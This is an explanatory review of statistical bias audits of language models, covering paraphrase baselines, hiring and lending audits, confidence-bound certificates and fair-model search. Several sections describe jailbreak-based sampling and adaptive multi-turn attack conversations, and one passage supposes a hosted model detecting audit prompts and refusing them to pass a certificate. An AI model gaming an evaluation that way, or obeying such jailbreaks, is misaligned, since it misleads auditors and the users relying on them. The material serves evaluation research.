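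But two significant effects need not be equally large, and one does not cancel the other. The right test would subtract one from the other, as the paper's test for MedQA does. The paper also reports a similar test on Q-Pain, a regression comparing race swaps with paraphrases, which found no significant effect of race. But that regression covered only Black men against white men and Asian men against white men, and neither comparison was among the five that had been significant.

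The method can detect real bias. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. For this test they recorded the direction of the change as well as its size. Changing the person from a man to a woman lowered the *log-odds* of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse") by about 0.5, a highly statistically significant result. If a model had been undecided between the two, this would lower the probability of "professor" from 50 to 38 per cent. But the models were rarely undecided, and gender swaps changed the larger model's answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

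The professors and nurses suggest a problem with another re-analysis, which used DiscrimEval, a set of decisions such as whether to grant a request, with the person's age, race and gender stated. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 over 70 scenarios, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Yet none of the 14 changes of race, gender or age had a significantly larger effect than paraphrases did. Those tests ignored whether a change made "yes" more or less likely. A paraphrase that raises the log-odds in half the scenarios and lowers them equally in the other half can move the probabilities as far as a change of race does, but its average effect is zero. Yang and colleagues report the average shift for each demographic change but not for the paraphrases, so their result doesn't rule out a consistent preference.

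### Changes in opposite directions

Any count of changed answers has the same weakness, because it ignores the direction of the changes. Suppose rewording the cases changes 130 of 919 diagnoses, about half of them towards a milder illness. Suppose changing the patients from men to women also changes 130, but all of them towards a milder illness. The rates are identical, yet the second result would be strong evidence of gender bias.

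Gao and colleagues' hiring audit shows the importance of direction in real data. They gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs in the US. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and names typical of white or Black Americans. The model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Only the pairs with different answers bear on the gap:

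| Model | Only the white name gets "yes" | Only the Black name gets "yes" | Pairs with different answers | Gap in favour of white names (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 |

If race makes no systematic difference, each disagreement is like a coin toss between the two names. GPT-oss-120b had 2,803 disagreements, so the counts for the two names would typically differ by about 53, the square root of 2,803. They differ by 39, which is unremarkable. For GPT-3.5-turbo they differ by 510, where 37 would be typical. But GPT-oss-120b changed its answer twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo, so an auditor who only counted changes would have called it more biased.

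A test of direction therefore needs a paraphrase baseline much less than a count of changed decisions does, because wording effects that favour neither group cancel out. Gao and colleagues ran no such baseline, and their gaps don't depend on one. But GPT-oss-120b's gap of zero is ambiguous. Its decisions may vary haphazardly with the name, or they may favour white names for some jobs and Black names for others. If exchanging one white name for another changed as many decisions as exchanging a white name for a Black one, haphazard sensitivity would be the better explanation.

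Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations, since every model from 2024 onwards either had no significant gap or favoured Black names. But GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in their earlier generation, and another audit found the opposite for GPT-3.5. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in Texas, changed names, pronouns and other signs of race and gender, and asked eight models for a rating from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 rated women and minority applicants moderately higher than men and white applicants, and it still did so when they varied the instructions. The two audits differ in the jobs, the documents and the form of the answer, so the finding that GPT-3.5 favours white applicants applies to one kind of application, and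 nobody has shown that it holds for hiring in general.

### Which null, and who writes the paraphrases

Yang and colleagues call the matched paraphrase "just one specific choice of null". As a simpler alternative, they began the medical cases with an irrelevant sentence saying that a family member had come along. Against this baseline, gender effects still didn't stand out, but uncertain and colourful wording now had large effects, probably because those rewordings change far more text than one added sentence does.

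When a prompt swaps names, a swap between two names of the same race and gender is a better control than a paraphrase. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency-room decisions, includes such a swap, such as Keisha to Aaliyah, alongside one that changes the gender and keeps the name. Changing Keisha to Aaliyah shows the effect of a new name better than rewording a sentence about symptoms does, because it alters the same part of the text as changing Keisha to Emily. *Counter-GAP* (2023) used a similar idea in tests of which person a pronoun refers to, measuring bias as a model's inconsistency across genders minus its inconsistency within a gender.

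Even a paraphrase baseline is a family of nulls, because different writers produce different paraphrases. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) shows how much the writer can matter in an audit of decisions on complaints about US financial companies. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different age, education, social class and place, with instructions to keep every fact. Three systems then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. For one system, the choice of rewriting model accounted for 47 per cent of the variation between versions of the same complaint, compared with about 1.6 per cent for consistent effects of the writer's supposed background.

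The reference distribution in such a test is therefore whatever the paraphrasing model tends to write, and nobody has argued that GPT-5.2's habits are the right standard. A rewording may also change the meaning. A doctor could reasonably take "fairly intense" pain a little more seriously than "somewhat intense" pain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes in meaning inflate the baseline and make real effects harder to detect. Priest had two other language models check the rewrites for altered facts. One flagged 3.3 per cent as materially changed and the other flagged 11.7 per cent, and they seldom agreed about which ones.

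Yang and colleagues suggest a more principled version: defining a distribution over acceptable small edits and testing the gender swap against it. With 999 paraphrases of each question, one could rank the swap among them and compute a Monte Carlo p-value for that question. Yang and colleagues currently use one paraphrase per question and average over many questions. More paraphrases would show whether a particular answer is unusually sensitive to gender, but they would all come from the same writer and share its habits.

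### No significant difference is not equality

Failing to exceed a baseline is weak evidence that two effects are equal, since a small or noisy study will usually fail to find a difference. To show that a difference is negligible, an analyst needs an *equivalence test*. The analyst first states a margin m, the largest difference that wouldn't matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least m in one direction or the other. The analyst usually runs two one-sided tests, one against a difference of m or more and the other against a difference of −m or less, and concludes that the effects are equivalent only if both tests reject. At the 5 per cent level, this is the same as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and m.

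For the smaller model on MedQA, the gender swap changed 0.8 percentage points more answers than rewording did. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the p-value of 0.272 implies a standard error of about 1.3 points and a 90 per cent interval from about −1.3 to 2.9 points. The two rates would therefore count as equivalent, narrowly, if the margin chosen in advance was 3 points, but not if it was 2. Even then, the result would show only that the two edits change answers about equally often, not that the model treats men and women alike.

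Yang and colleagues say that readers should take their null results as a failure to distinguish gender from rewording, not as proof that gender has no effect. But elsewhere they call the MedPerturb results "strong evidence" that the earlier findings reflected general sensitivity to prompts. With 100 cases, one extra percentage point of changed answers is a single patient, so those tests could easily miss a small effect of gender.

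Priest ran equivalence tests with a margin of one percentage point for differences in how often customers get money. Among 1,000 complaints held out for the final analysis, every gap by age, education or class passed. The largest was 0.47 points, in favour of college-educated writing. But the system paid out on only 8.6 per cent of complaints, so a one-point margin would allow one group to get money about 12 per cent less often than another. Priest also chose the margins after seeing the results, and he presents them as benchmarks of size, not as a test of whether the gaps matter. When he pooled these complaints with 2,000 earlier ones, one gap by social class was 0.84 points, and its interval extended past the margin.

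### Unstable answers can do harm too

A model that is no more sensitive to gender than to rewording may still be unfit for use, because a wrong diagnosis is just as bad for a patient when it results from a change of wording as when it results from her gender. Each MedQA question has one correct answer, and Yang and colleagues removed the questions where gender mattered to the diagnosis. So whenever a harmless rewording changes the answer, at least one of the two answers is wrong. This happened with the smaller model on 130 of 919 questions.

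The two faults also need different remedies. In Priest's audit, two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time, depending on the system, although the average gaps between groups were tiny. He then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite complaints in one plain style before any decision was made. This nearly removed that model's gaps by education and class, but did not clearly make its decisions on individual complaints more consistent. For another system, it reversed two of the gaps, so styles that had done slightly better now did slightly worse.

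### Can race or gender change alone?

A matched paraphrase controls for how many words an edit changes, but not for everything those words suggest. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) showed that Americans more readily recognise a name as Black if it is common among the children of less-educated Black mothers. Researchers who pick unmistakably Black names may therefore also pick names that suggest a poorer family. If Lakisha gets fewer interviews than Emily, employers may be reacting to race, class or both.

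One reply is to signal race in several ways and check whether the result holds. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024, revised 2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues varied the credit score and race on real US mortgage applications and asked eight language models for recommendations. When race was stated outright, their main model, GPT-4 Turbo, approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with otherwise identical applications, and recommended interest rates 0.35 points higher. Black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher for the same chance of approval. Gaps also appeared when race was signaled only by the applicant's name, or only by a city with a larger or smaller Black population. A name and a city suggest different other things about an applicant, so a quirk of one signal is unlikely to explain all three results.

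The lending gaps also run in a consistent direction, so they are harder to attribute to general sensitivity to prompt changes than the result in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025). In that paper, stating a different race changed the recommended interest rate in 51 per cent of cases under a simple prompt. But the gaps in Bowen and colleagues' study still depended on the instructions, since telling the model to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap by about 60 per cent.

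Using several signals of race can't separate its effect from that of class if every signal also suggests class. Names, cities and the word "Black" may each signal lower wealth to a model, because race and wealth are associated in its training texts. Some researchers therefore make narrower claims. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of résumé screening, uses its race and gender labels as shorthand for the signals that names carry, not as facts about the applicants. Yang and colleagues likewise say their tests measure the average effect of particular edits, not of gender itself.

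The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann makes a more radical objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). She denies that race is a separable treatment. On her view, being Black in the United States consists partly in the social position and meanings that go with the category, so one cannot hold all of those fixed and change only race. Researchers might respond to Gaddis's finding by choosing names that differ in race but not in class. Kohler-Hausmann's argument implies that the more of these associations they remove, the less of race is left to test.

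The statisticians D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that such studies should treat perceived race as the cause, since an experimenter can change what a decision-maker believes about an applicant. The experiment can then be described without switching anyone's race. Gaebler and colleagues checked something similar for language models by asking them to state the applicants' race and gender, and in most cases the models gave the intended answer more than 90 per cent of the time. Kohler-Hausmann can answer that perceiving someone as Black already means applying those social meanings, so the effect of the perception still isn't the effect of one isolated trait.

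Kohler-Hausmann's argument is a good reason not to describe a name swap as measuring the effect of race with everything else equal, but it is a much weaker objection to the audit itself. If a lender's model charges an applicant more when only the name is changed, the lender has to justify the difference, whether the model inferred race, class or both. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that discrimination exists, but holds that calling a difference discriminatory takes a moral judgement about what the category means and how people may be treated because of it, and a statistical baseline can't supply that judgement.

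Passing the test is weaker evidence of fairness than failing it is of bias. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a system that deletes names, pronouns and other clear signs of race and gender before it rates an applicant. Swapping those details could never change its ratings, but it might still give low marks to graduates of colleges that many Black applicants attend, or to anyone with a gap in employment, which is more common among mothers.

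## Certificates of unbiased behaviour from random prompts

An auditor who swaps the patient's gender in 919 questions learns how a model handles those 919. Companies and regulators also want to know about the prompts that nobody tried. A *certificate* is a statement that, with given confidence, the rate of some behaviour under a stated distribution of prompts lies within given bounds. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a method called LLMCert-B (formerly QuaCer-B) to issue such certificates for the probability that a language model answers without bias. Every model they test gets a certificate, and a badly biased model gets one with low bounds, so having a certificate does not imply approval.

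### How the prompts are drawn

Each certificate starts from one counterfactual pair. For gender, Chaudhary and colleagues took 250 unfinished sentences about professions from BOLD, a dataset for studying bias in generated text, and asked the model to complete each one about a man and about a woman. For race, they took 48 stereotypes from a benchmark called DecodingTrust, such as the claim that a group has a drug problem. They put each to the model once about Black people and once about white people. The rest of the procedure is the same for both:

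1. Draw a random prefix and put it in front of both prompts.
2. Submit the two prompts separately.
3. Run a bias detector on the two answers, which returns 1 for bias and 0 for no bias.
4. Repeat with a new prefix until there are 50 results.

The simplest prefixes are gibberish made of 100 tokens, each drawn uniformly at random from the model's whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^450 such prefixes. The second kind starts from a well-known *jailbreak*, a text written to make a model ignore its safety training, which the team had edited to ask for biased answers. At every break in this text, the program inserts each instruction from another jailbreak with probability 0.2. It then gives each token a 0.01 probability of being replaced by a random one. The third kind adds small random noise to the model's internal numerical representation of the jailbreak.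 This works only on open models, and no user could type such a prefix.

The gender detector uses a classifier to rate how favourably a text portrays the person it describes. It flags a pair if the ratings of the two answers differ by more than a threshold, or if either answer is rated badly enough by itself. The race detector looks for phrases such as "I agree" and flags a pair if the model accepts the stereotype about only one group.

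### The Clopper–Pearson interval

The 50 results are independent draws. The usual standard error is uninformative when all the results are the same, so Chaudhary and colleagues use an exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

Suppose k of n results are unbiased. We can then calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true probability of an unbiased result. The lower bound is the probability at which a sample of n would have a 2.5 per cent chance of containing k *or more* unbiased results. If the true probability were any lower, a result this good would be too unlikely to be credible. The upper bound is the probability at which the chance of k *or fewer* is 2.5 per cent.

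If all 50 results are unbiased, the lower bound is the value of p for which

p^50 = 0.025,

which is about 0.929. The upper bound is 1, because a model that never shows bias would produce this result every time. If 45 of 50 are unbiased, the interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.97. At 0.78 there is a 2.5 per cent chance of 45 or more unbiased results, and at 0.97 there is a 2.5 per cent chance of 45 or fewer.

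The interval misses the true value only if the count lands in one of the two tails, each of which has a probability of at most 2.5 per cent. The interval therefore contains the true value at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever that value is. Chaudhary and colleagues confirmed this with simulated results for 11 true values between 0 and 1. The 95 per cent rate applies over many uses of the method, so some individual certificates will be wrong.

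Fifty draws can't certify a probability of unbiased behaviour above 0.929, even if the model is never biased. With 200 unbiased draws out of 200, the lower bound rises to 0.982, and very rare failures need far larger samples. A sample with no biased responses also can't show that the model is ever biased. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism for harmful outputs, since if none appears in the sample, the lower bound on their probability is zero, which adds no information.

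### The bounds for nine models

Chaudhary and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 and 2024. These are results for gender. The second and third columns give the share of unbiased answers without any prefix and with the plain jailbreak, and the last two give average certified bounds:

| Model | No prefix | Plain jailbreak | Gibberish prefixes | Mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
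| Llama-2 13B | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.22 to 0.42 |

The other three models, a smaller Llama-2 and two versions of Vicuna, had average lower bounds of 0.90 or more in each of the last two columns.

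The GPT-4 results show the method's value most clearly. The model resisted the plain jailbreak almost every time but gave biased answers to random variations on it, which a benchmark using only the fixed text would have missed. The variations can also weaken an attack. On the race prompts, the larger Vicuna model was unbiased 76.2 per cent of the time under the plain jailbreak, while its bounds under the mixed jailbreaks were 0.92 to 1.00. Gibberish affected that model more than the mixed jailbreaks did, with bounds of 0.71 to 0.92.

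The six models are indistinguishable in the gibberish column because nearly all of them reached the highest score that 50 draws allow. Mistral's bounds there look just like Claude's, and they don't show how either model responds to jailbreaks.

The last two columns give the averages of 250 lower bounds and 250 upper bounds, and an average of bounds isn't itself a confidence interval. Mistral's average interval for mixed jailbreaks is 0.20 wide, but it would be about 0.27 wide if every sentence had led to bias about equally often. Clopper–Pearson intervals are narrowest near 0 and 1, so Mistral must have given biased completions of some sentences nearly every time and of others seldom, which the average doesn't show. Pooling the 12,500 draws would give an estimate of the average rate of bias over all 250 sentences to within one percentage point.

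Issuing more certificates also creates more chances of error. If each of 250 certificates has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, as many as a dozen may well be wrong. The standard remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of certificates. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) combines it with Clopper–Pearson bounds. For all 250 certificates to hold with 95 per cent confidence, each may have only a 0.02 per cent chance of being wrong. At that level, 50 unbiased results out of 50 certify only that the probability of an unbiased result is at least 0.83.

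### What the certificate covers

A gender certificate with bounds of 0.929 and 1 for gibberish prefixes applies to one model, one detector and one pair of prompts. If someone draws another such prefix and puts it before these prompts, the probability that the detector finds no bias in the model's answers is at least 0.929, according to a method that is right at least 95 per cent of the time.

That leaves out every other sentence, every other kind of prefix, and the worst case. Up to 7.1 per cent of the 10^450 gibberish prefixes may still produce bias, which is an enormous number. Chaudhary and colleagues accept this and describe their certificates as being about average behaviour. They argue that any language model will give a biased answer to some prompt, so only the rate of biased answers is informative. This is reasonable for ordinary users, who don't hunt for bad prompts, but an attacker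 does and needs only one.

A certificate also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Developers often compress models to run them on cheaper hardware, and *QuantiBias* (2026) documents cases where compression made open-ended answers more biased while refusals and multiple-choice measures of bias stayed flat. A developer who certified the full model and released the compressed one might not notice the added bias. Results also depend on the software around the model. Chaudhary and colleagues switched off Gemini's safety filters to study the model by itself, so the low bounds they found for Gemini don't describe what users of the filtered product would have seen.

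Refusals count as unbiased, so a model that refused every request would earn a perfect certificate. Refusals partly explain several of the high scores. Claude and Llama often declined to answer, as did GPT-4 on the race prompts.

### When the detector is wrong

The team checked the gender detector against crowd workers, three of whom judged each of 490 pairs of answers. The detector matched the majority verdict on 76 per cent of the pairs. When it flagged a pair as biased, the workers agreed 93 per cent of the time, but it flagged only 50 per cent of the pairs that they considered biased (its *recall*).

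Let θ be the true share of biased pairs, s the recall, and f the share of unbiased pairs that the detector wrongly flags. The share that it flags in total is

d = sθ + f(1 − θ).

Epidemiologists have long used this equation for imperfect medical tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models. Since the last term can't be negative, θ is at most d/s. After 50 clean draws, d is at most 0.071. If recall is one half, the true share of biased pairs may therefore be as high as 0.142, and the lower bound on unbiased answers falls from 0.929 to 0.858. With 45 clean draws out of 50, the lower bound falls from 0.78 to about 0.56.

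If f is known, one can solve the equation for θ:

θ = (d − f)/(s − f).

The team's three percentages imply that the workers found bias in about 45 per cent of the pairs and the detector wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the others. After 50 clean draws, θ is then at most about 0.09, a much tighter bound than 0.142. But the 3 per cent is based on roughly eight pairs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction along with a confidence interval, which has to allow for uncertainty in s and f as well as in d.

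Using error rates measured on other models adds a further risk. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that when a detector is weak, so that s − f is small, the correction magnifies any mismatch between those models and the one under test. The crowd workers' pairs came from seven models, 70 from each. If bias in one model's answers is subtler and the detector catches only a quarter of the biased ones, 50 clean draws are compatible with bias in 28 per cent of that model's answers.

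Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the low recall makes their bounds too favourable. They also think the workers missed some real bias, so the human verdicts are also imperfect. Less convincingly, they write that a certificate often smooths out the detector's errors because it combines many observations. That would be true if missed cases and false alarms cancelled out. But with a recall of one half and no false alarms, even a million draws would only give a precise estimate of half the true rate.

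The race detector has a different flaw, which is that it counts random inconsistency as bias. Suppose a model agrees with any stereotype half the time at random, whichever group it concerns. Its answers for two groups will differ in half of all draws, and the detector will report bias each time. With three groups, the answers will not all match in three quarters of draws. When the team added a third group, Asian people, in tests on Mistral, the model's bounds under the noisy jailbreaks fell from 0.46–0.73 to 0.20–0.46. The team attributes part of the drop to this effect. A paraphrase baseline like that of Yang and colleagues would help separate such inconsistency from bias.

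### From test prompts to real ones

Hardly anybody begins a request with 100 random tokens, so a certificate for gibberish prefixes is useful only if it carries over to the *deployment distribution*, the inputs and circumstances that the model meets in real use. There is a general bound for such a change. Write p(x) for the probability of input x in the test, q(x) for its probability in deployment, and r(x) for the chance that the model fails on it. If no input is more than w times likelier in deployment than in the test, then q(x) ≤ w p(x) for every x, and so

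Σ q(x) r(x) ≤ w Σ p(x) r(x).

The left side is the failure rate in deployment, and the right side is w times the failure rate in the test. No better bound is possible without further information. If loan applications make up 1 per cent of test prompts and 20 per cent of deployment prompts, and the model fails on exactly those, its failure rate will be 1 per cent in the test and 20 per cent in deployment.

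With w = 20 and a tested bound of 0.071, the bound on the failure rate in deployment is 1.42, which is uninformative because no rate can exceed 1. Fifty draws without a failure are informative only if w is below about 14. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 5 per cent in deployment with w = 20, the tested bound would have to be 0.25 per cent, which takes about 1,474 draws without a failure.

Even that assumes a modest w, and for gibberish prefixes w is enormous. Any particular sequence of 100 tokens has a probability of about 10^−450 in the test. If one real prompt in a million begins with a particular English passage of that length, w is at least 10^444. If real users write anything that the sampler could never produce, such as a prompt without a prefix, w is infinite. The bound allows for every failure falling on prompts that the test almost never samples. That may be too pessimistic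 for most models, but in the table of results, Mistral's certified rate of unbiased answers went from at least 0.92 to at most 0.42, on average, when only the prefixes changed.

### Driving, privacy and conversations

Later work has made it much easier to write certificates for other distributions. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language in which a user describes how to draw scenarios. The software then samples prompts and computes the bounds. The researchers used it to test how well models answer questions about images of street scenes from a driving simulator, such as whether a right turn was possible. With 200 scenes for each kind of weather, the bounds on the probability that Alibaba's Qwen2-VL answered correctly were 0.78 to 0.88 in clear weather and 0.03 to 0.10 in heavy rain.

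Separate certificates like these partly address the problem of changing distributions. Suppose it rains during a tenth of a driver's right turns, and the simulated scenes are otherwise realistic. With at least 90 per cent confidence, the overall rate of correct answers lies between about 0.71 (0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.03) and about 0.80 (0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.10). Someone who drives in rain more or less often can reweight the same two results. This works only for conditions that the tester thought of and sampled separately, so fog, for example, would need its own certificate.

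The choice of statistic still needs scrutiny, because a right turn was possible in every scene, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent. The wrong answers in the rain were refusals to turn, and in the paper's example, Qwen2-VL's answer cites poor visibility. The *Lumos* abstract calls such responses unsafe, but needless caution is a milder fault than the one found in another model, LLaVA, whose answer in one scene was to carry on towards a barrier.

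*Lumos* can also avoid the detector's errors when a program can check a property exactly. In a test of whether models reveal private email addresses, a verifier calculated bounds on the total probability of a leak over all the answers that a model could give to each prompt. Averaged over ten tests of 50 prompts each, the certified probability that Qwen-3 (4B) keeps the address private was between 0.52 and 0.76. The ordinary method, with one sampled answer per prompt at the default settings, gave 0.94 to 0.99. The two sets of bounds describe different distributions of answers, so both can be right, and a user needs to know which distribution a certificate refers to. No program can decide exactly whether a text is biased, so the team still relies on outside judges for that. They say that the results depend on the judge's accuracy and that building flawless judges is an open problem.

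Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, certify whole conversations. They arrange harmful and innocuous-looking questions in a network, with links between questions of similar meaning, and draw a sequence of questions from it. In the simplest version, they draw each question independently. In another, they follow the links, so the conversation stays on its subject. In a third, the choice of question depends on how the model responds. If the model answers, the next question is likely to be closer to a harmful goal, such as building a bomb, and if it refuses, the next is likely to be further away. A judge decides whether any answer in the conversation gave the harmful information. For the worst model, the lower bound on the probability of such an answer reached 70 per cent.

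An adaptive sampler behaves more like a real attacker than a fixed list does, but the researchers still designed its distribution. They illustrate their bounds with a benchmark of 20 attacks of five questions each, whose 100 questions can form 10^10 five-question sequences. They say a lower bound of 0.4 would mean that at least 40 per cent of these sequences succeed. This is correct if all sequences are equally likely, as in their illustration, but not for the samplers that follow links or adapt. Those samplers produce some sequences more often than others, so a few frequent ones could account for most of the successes.

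High failure rates are nevertheless the most dependable results of this work. If the detector misses failures, a low certified failure rate can't be trusted, but a high one is vulnerable only to false alarms, which anyone can check for by reading the conversations. A high rate is also still informative when prompts in real use are distributed differently from the sampled ones. The model may fail less often in real use, but the failures exist and the developer can study them.

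Reassuring bounds are harder to get for conversations. Suppose that at every turn, whatever came before, the model answers safely with a probability of at least 0.929. The guaranteed probability that every answer is safe is then 0.929^10, or about 0.48, over ten turns and about 0.23 over twenty. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) presents a method meant to give tighter bounds. It sorts the states of a conversation into groups, then bounds the chance of staying safe within a group and of moving safely between groups. This helps with the arithmetic of long conversations, but it doesn't correct for a biased judge or extend the guarantee to an untested version of the model.

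### Who should draw the prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues invite developers to choose their own prompts, detector, sample size and confidence level. This makes sense for a company looking for faults in its own product, since it knows its users best. It is less suitable for convincing other people, because a sample that the audited company chose itself can mislead even if every answer in it is genuine.

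Suppose a model gives biased answers to 10 per cent of prompts. The chance of 50 clean results is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent, so an honest certificate would almost certainly reveal the problem. But each certificate takes only a minute or two to produce, so a developer could try 500 batches in 8 to 17 hours and would have about a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one clean batch. If the developer published only that batch, it would certify an unbiased rate of at least 0.929, and readers could not tell from its 50 results that the other 499 batches existed. Stopping when the results look good has a similar effect. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds* notes that Clopper–Pearson bounds fluctuate as results come in, and the 95 per cent guarantee assumes that someone fixed the number of draws in advance.

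An auditor who draws the sample has less reason to do any of this, but may still have a stake in the result, such as wanting to expose a scandal. Announcing the plan beforehand restrains auditors and developers alike. A computer generates random choices from a starting number called a *seed*, and the same program with the same seed always produces the same prompts. If the auditor publishes the program, the detector, the number of draws and the seed before seeing any answers, nobody can quietly discard an unwelcome batch, and outsiders can regenerate the prompts and repeat the test. They can also debate whether the distribution is relevant before anyone knows whom the result will favour.

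The developer should commit to a version of the model before learning the seed. A developer who learns the seed early can generate the 50 prompts and train the model to answer them well, and the results would then not be evidence about the other 10^450 prompts. Once the developer has committed, the seed can come from a source that neither side controls, such as a later lottery draw that both have agreed to use. Alternatively, the auditor can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed at the start and reveal the seed after the test, so that everyone can check that it didn't change.

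Keeping the seed secret doesn't help if the distribution is easy to recognise. A hosted model could detect 100 tokens of gibberish at the start of a prompt and refuse to answer. Since refusals count as unbiased, it would pass every time without changing how it treats real users. The auditor can guard against this by drawing prompts that look like ordinary traffic, which would also keep w small.

Companies already take part in such testing. *Lumos* cites Amazon's technical report on its Nova 2 models as an example of industry adopting statistical certification. Three of the six people who wrote the study of conversations worked at Amazon, and the study ranks Amazon's Nova Premier and Claude Sonnet 4 as the safest models it tested. There is no sign that anyone picked the sample to get this result, but the ranking would carry more weight if an outside auditor repeated the test with freshly drawn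 conversations.

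## Searching for less discriminatory lending models

A certificate describes an existing model, but under US law, a lending case can also depend on a model the lender never built. If a lender's model approves a smaller share of Black applicants than of white ones, a court may ask whether the lender could have used another model that predicts repayment just as well with a smaller gap in approval rates.

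The question comes from *disparate impact* doctrine, which covers rules that apply to everyone alike but burden one group more. Deliberate discrimination is a separate claim, called *disparate treatment*. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, divide a case into three steps. First, a rejected applicant shows that approval rates differ between groups. Second, the lender replies that its model serves a legitimate business goal, such as predicting default. Third, the applicant can still win by producing a *less discriminatory alternative*, a model that serves that goal equally well with a smaller gap in approval rates. This model has the same role as an illustrative map in a voting case. Few cases reach the third step, so courts have said little about how to search for an alternative.

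### Why so many models are equally good

The *Rashomon set* is the set of models for a task that are nearly as accurate as the best one. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) treat two models as the same if they make the same decisions on the data, so there are 2^N possible models for N applicants. For 1,000 applicants, that is about 10^301 models, and even a small Rashomon set among them is far too large to list.

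Suppose the best possible model decides all 1,000 cases correctly, and the lender would accept up to ten errors. About 2.7 x 10^23 models qualify. About 99 per cent of them make all ten errors, because each extra error allows many more combinations of wrong decisions. Dai and colleagues prove more generally that, in large datasets, the average acceptable model performs as badly as the tolerance allows.

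Suppose that 200 of the applicants are Black, and that the best model approves half of them and 60 per cent of the other 800. Approving ten more Black applicants would cut the gap from ten percentage points to five, but only about 1 in 15 billion of the ten-error models does this. In most of the others, the errors fall in both groups and barely change the gap. A lender that picks an accurate model at random will therefore get a typical gap, although much smaller gaps are possible. Dai and colleagues conclude that lenders have to search deliberately for fairer models.

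They also warn that ordinary training may not be able to produce some of these models. A real model has to sort applicants by features such as income and past defaults, and it cannot legally approve people because of their race.

### Drawing models by retraining

In practice, a lender draws models by retraining with a different random seed, resampled training data, fewer features, or different settings, such as the depth of a decision tree. Each method is a sampler with its own reference distribution and reaches its own part of the Rashomon set.

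Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much retraining can change a model's accuracy and its gap in favourable predictions between white people and everyone else. They used three public datasets to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether someone in Alabama had a job, and whether a 2017 mortgage application in New York led to a loan. They drew 45 subsamples of 3,000 records from each dataset and trained 5,000 models on every subsample by each of six methods, about four million models in all. The gap often varied by about 20 percentage points from the lowest model to the highest, while accuracy usually varied by less than five.

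Three of the methods were standard ones. The other three were the same methods combined with Fairlearn, a software package that limits the gap during training. These are the averages for the mortgage data:

| Method | Gap, standard (points) | Accuracy, standard | Gap, with Fairlearn (points) | Accuracy, with Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 30.0 | 73.4% | 24.1 | 73.3% |
| Random forest | 19.2 | 74.8% | 16.4 | 75.1% |
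| Gradient-boosted trees | 19.4 | 78.0% | 17.7 | 78.0% |

The gaps for the standard logistic models had a standard deviation of only 2.1 points, so the average gap for boosted trees is about five standard deviations below the logistic average. A lender could retrain a logistic regression thousands of times, find no gap close to 19 points, and miss a type of model that is both more accurate and less discriminatory. Fairlearn also lowered the average gap for every method, with almost no loss of accuracy.

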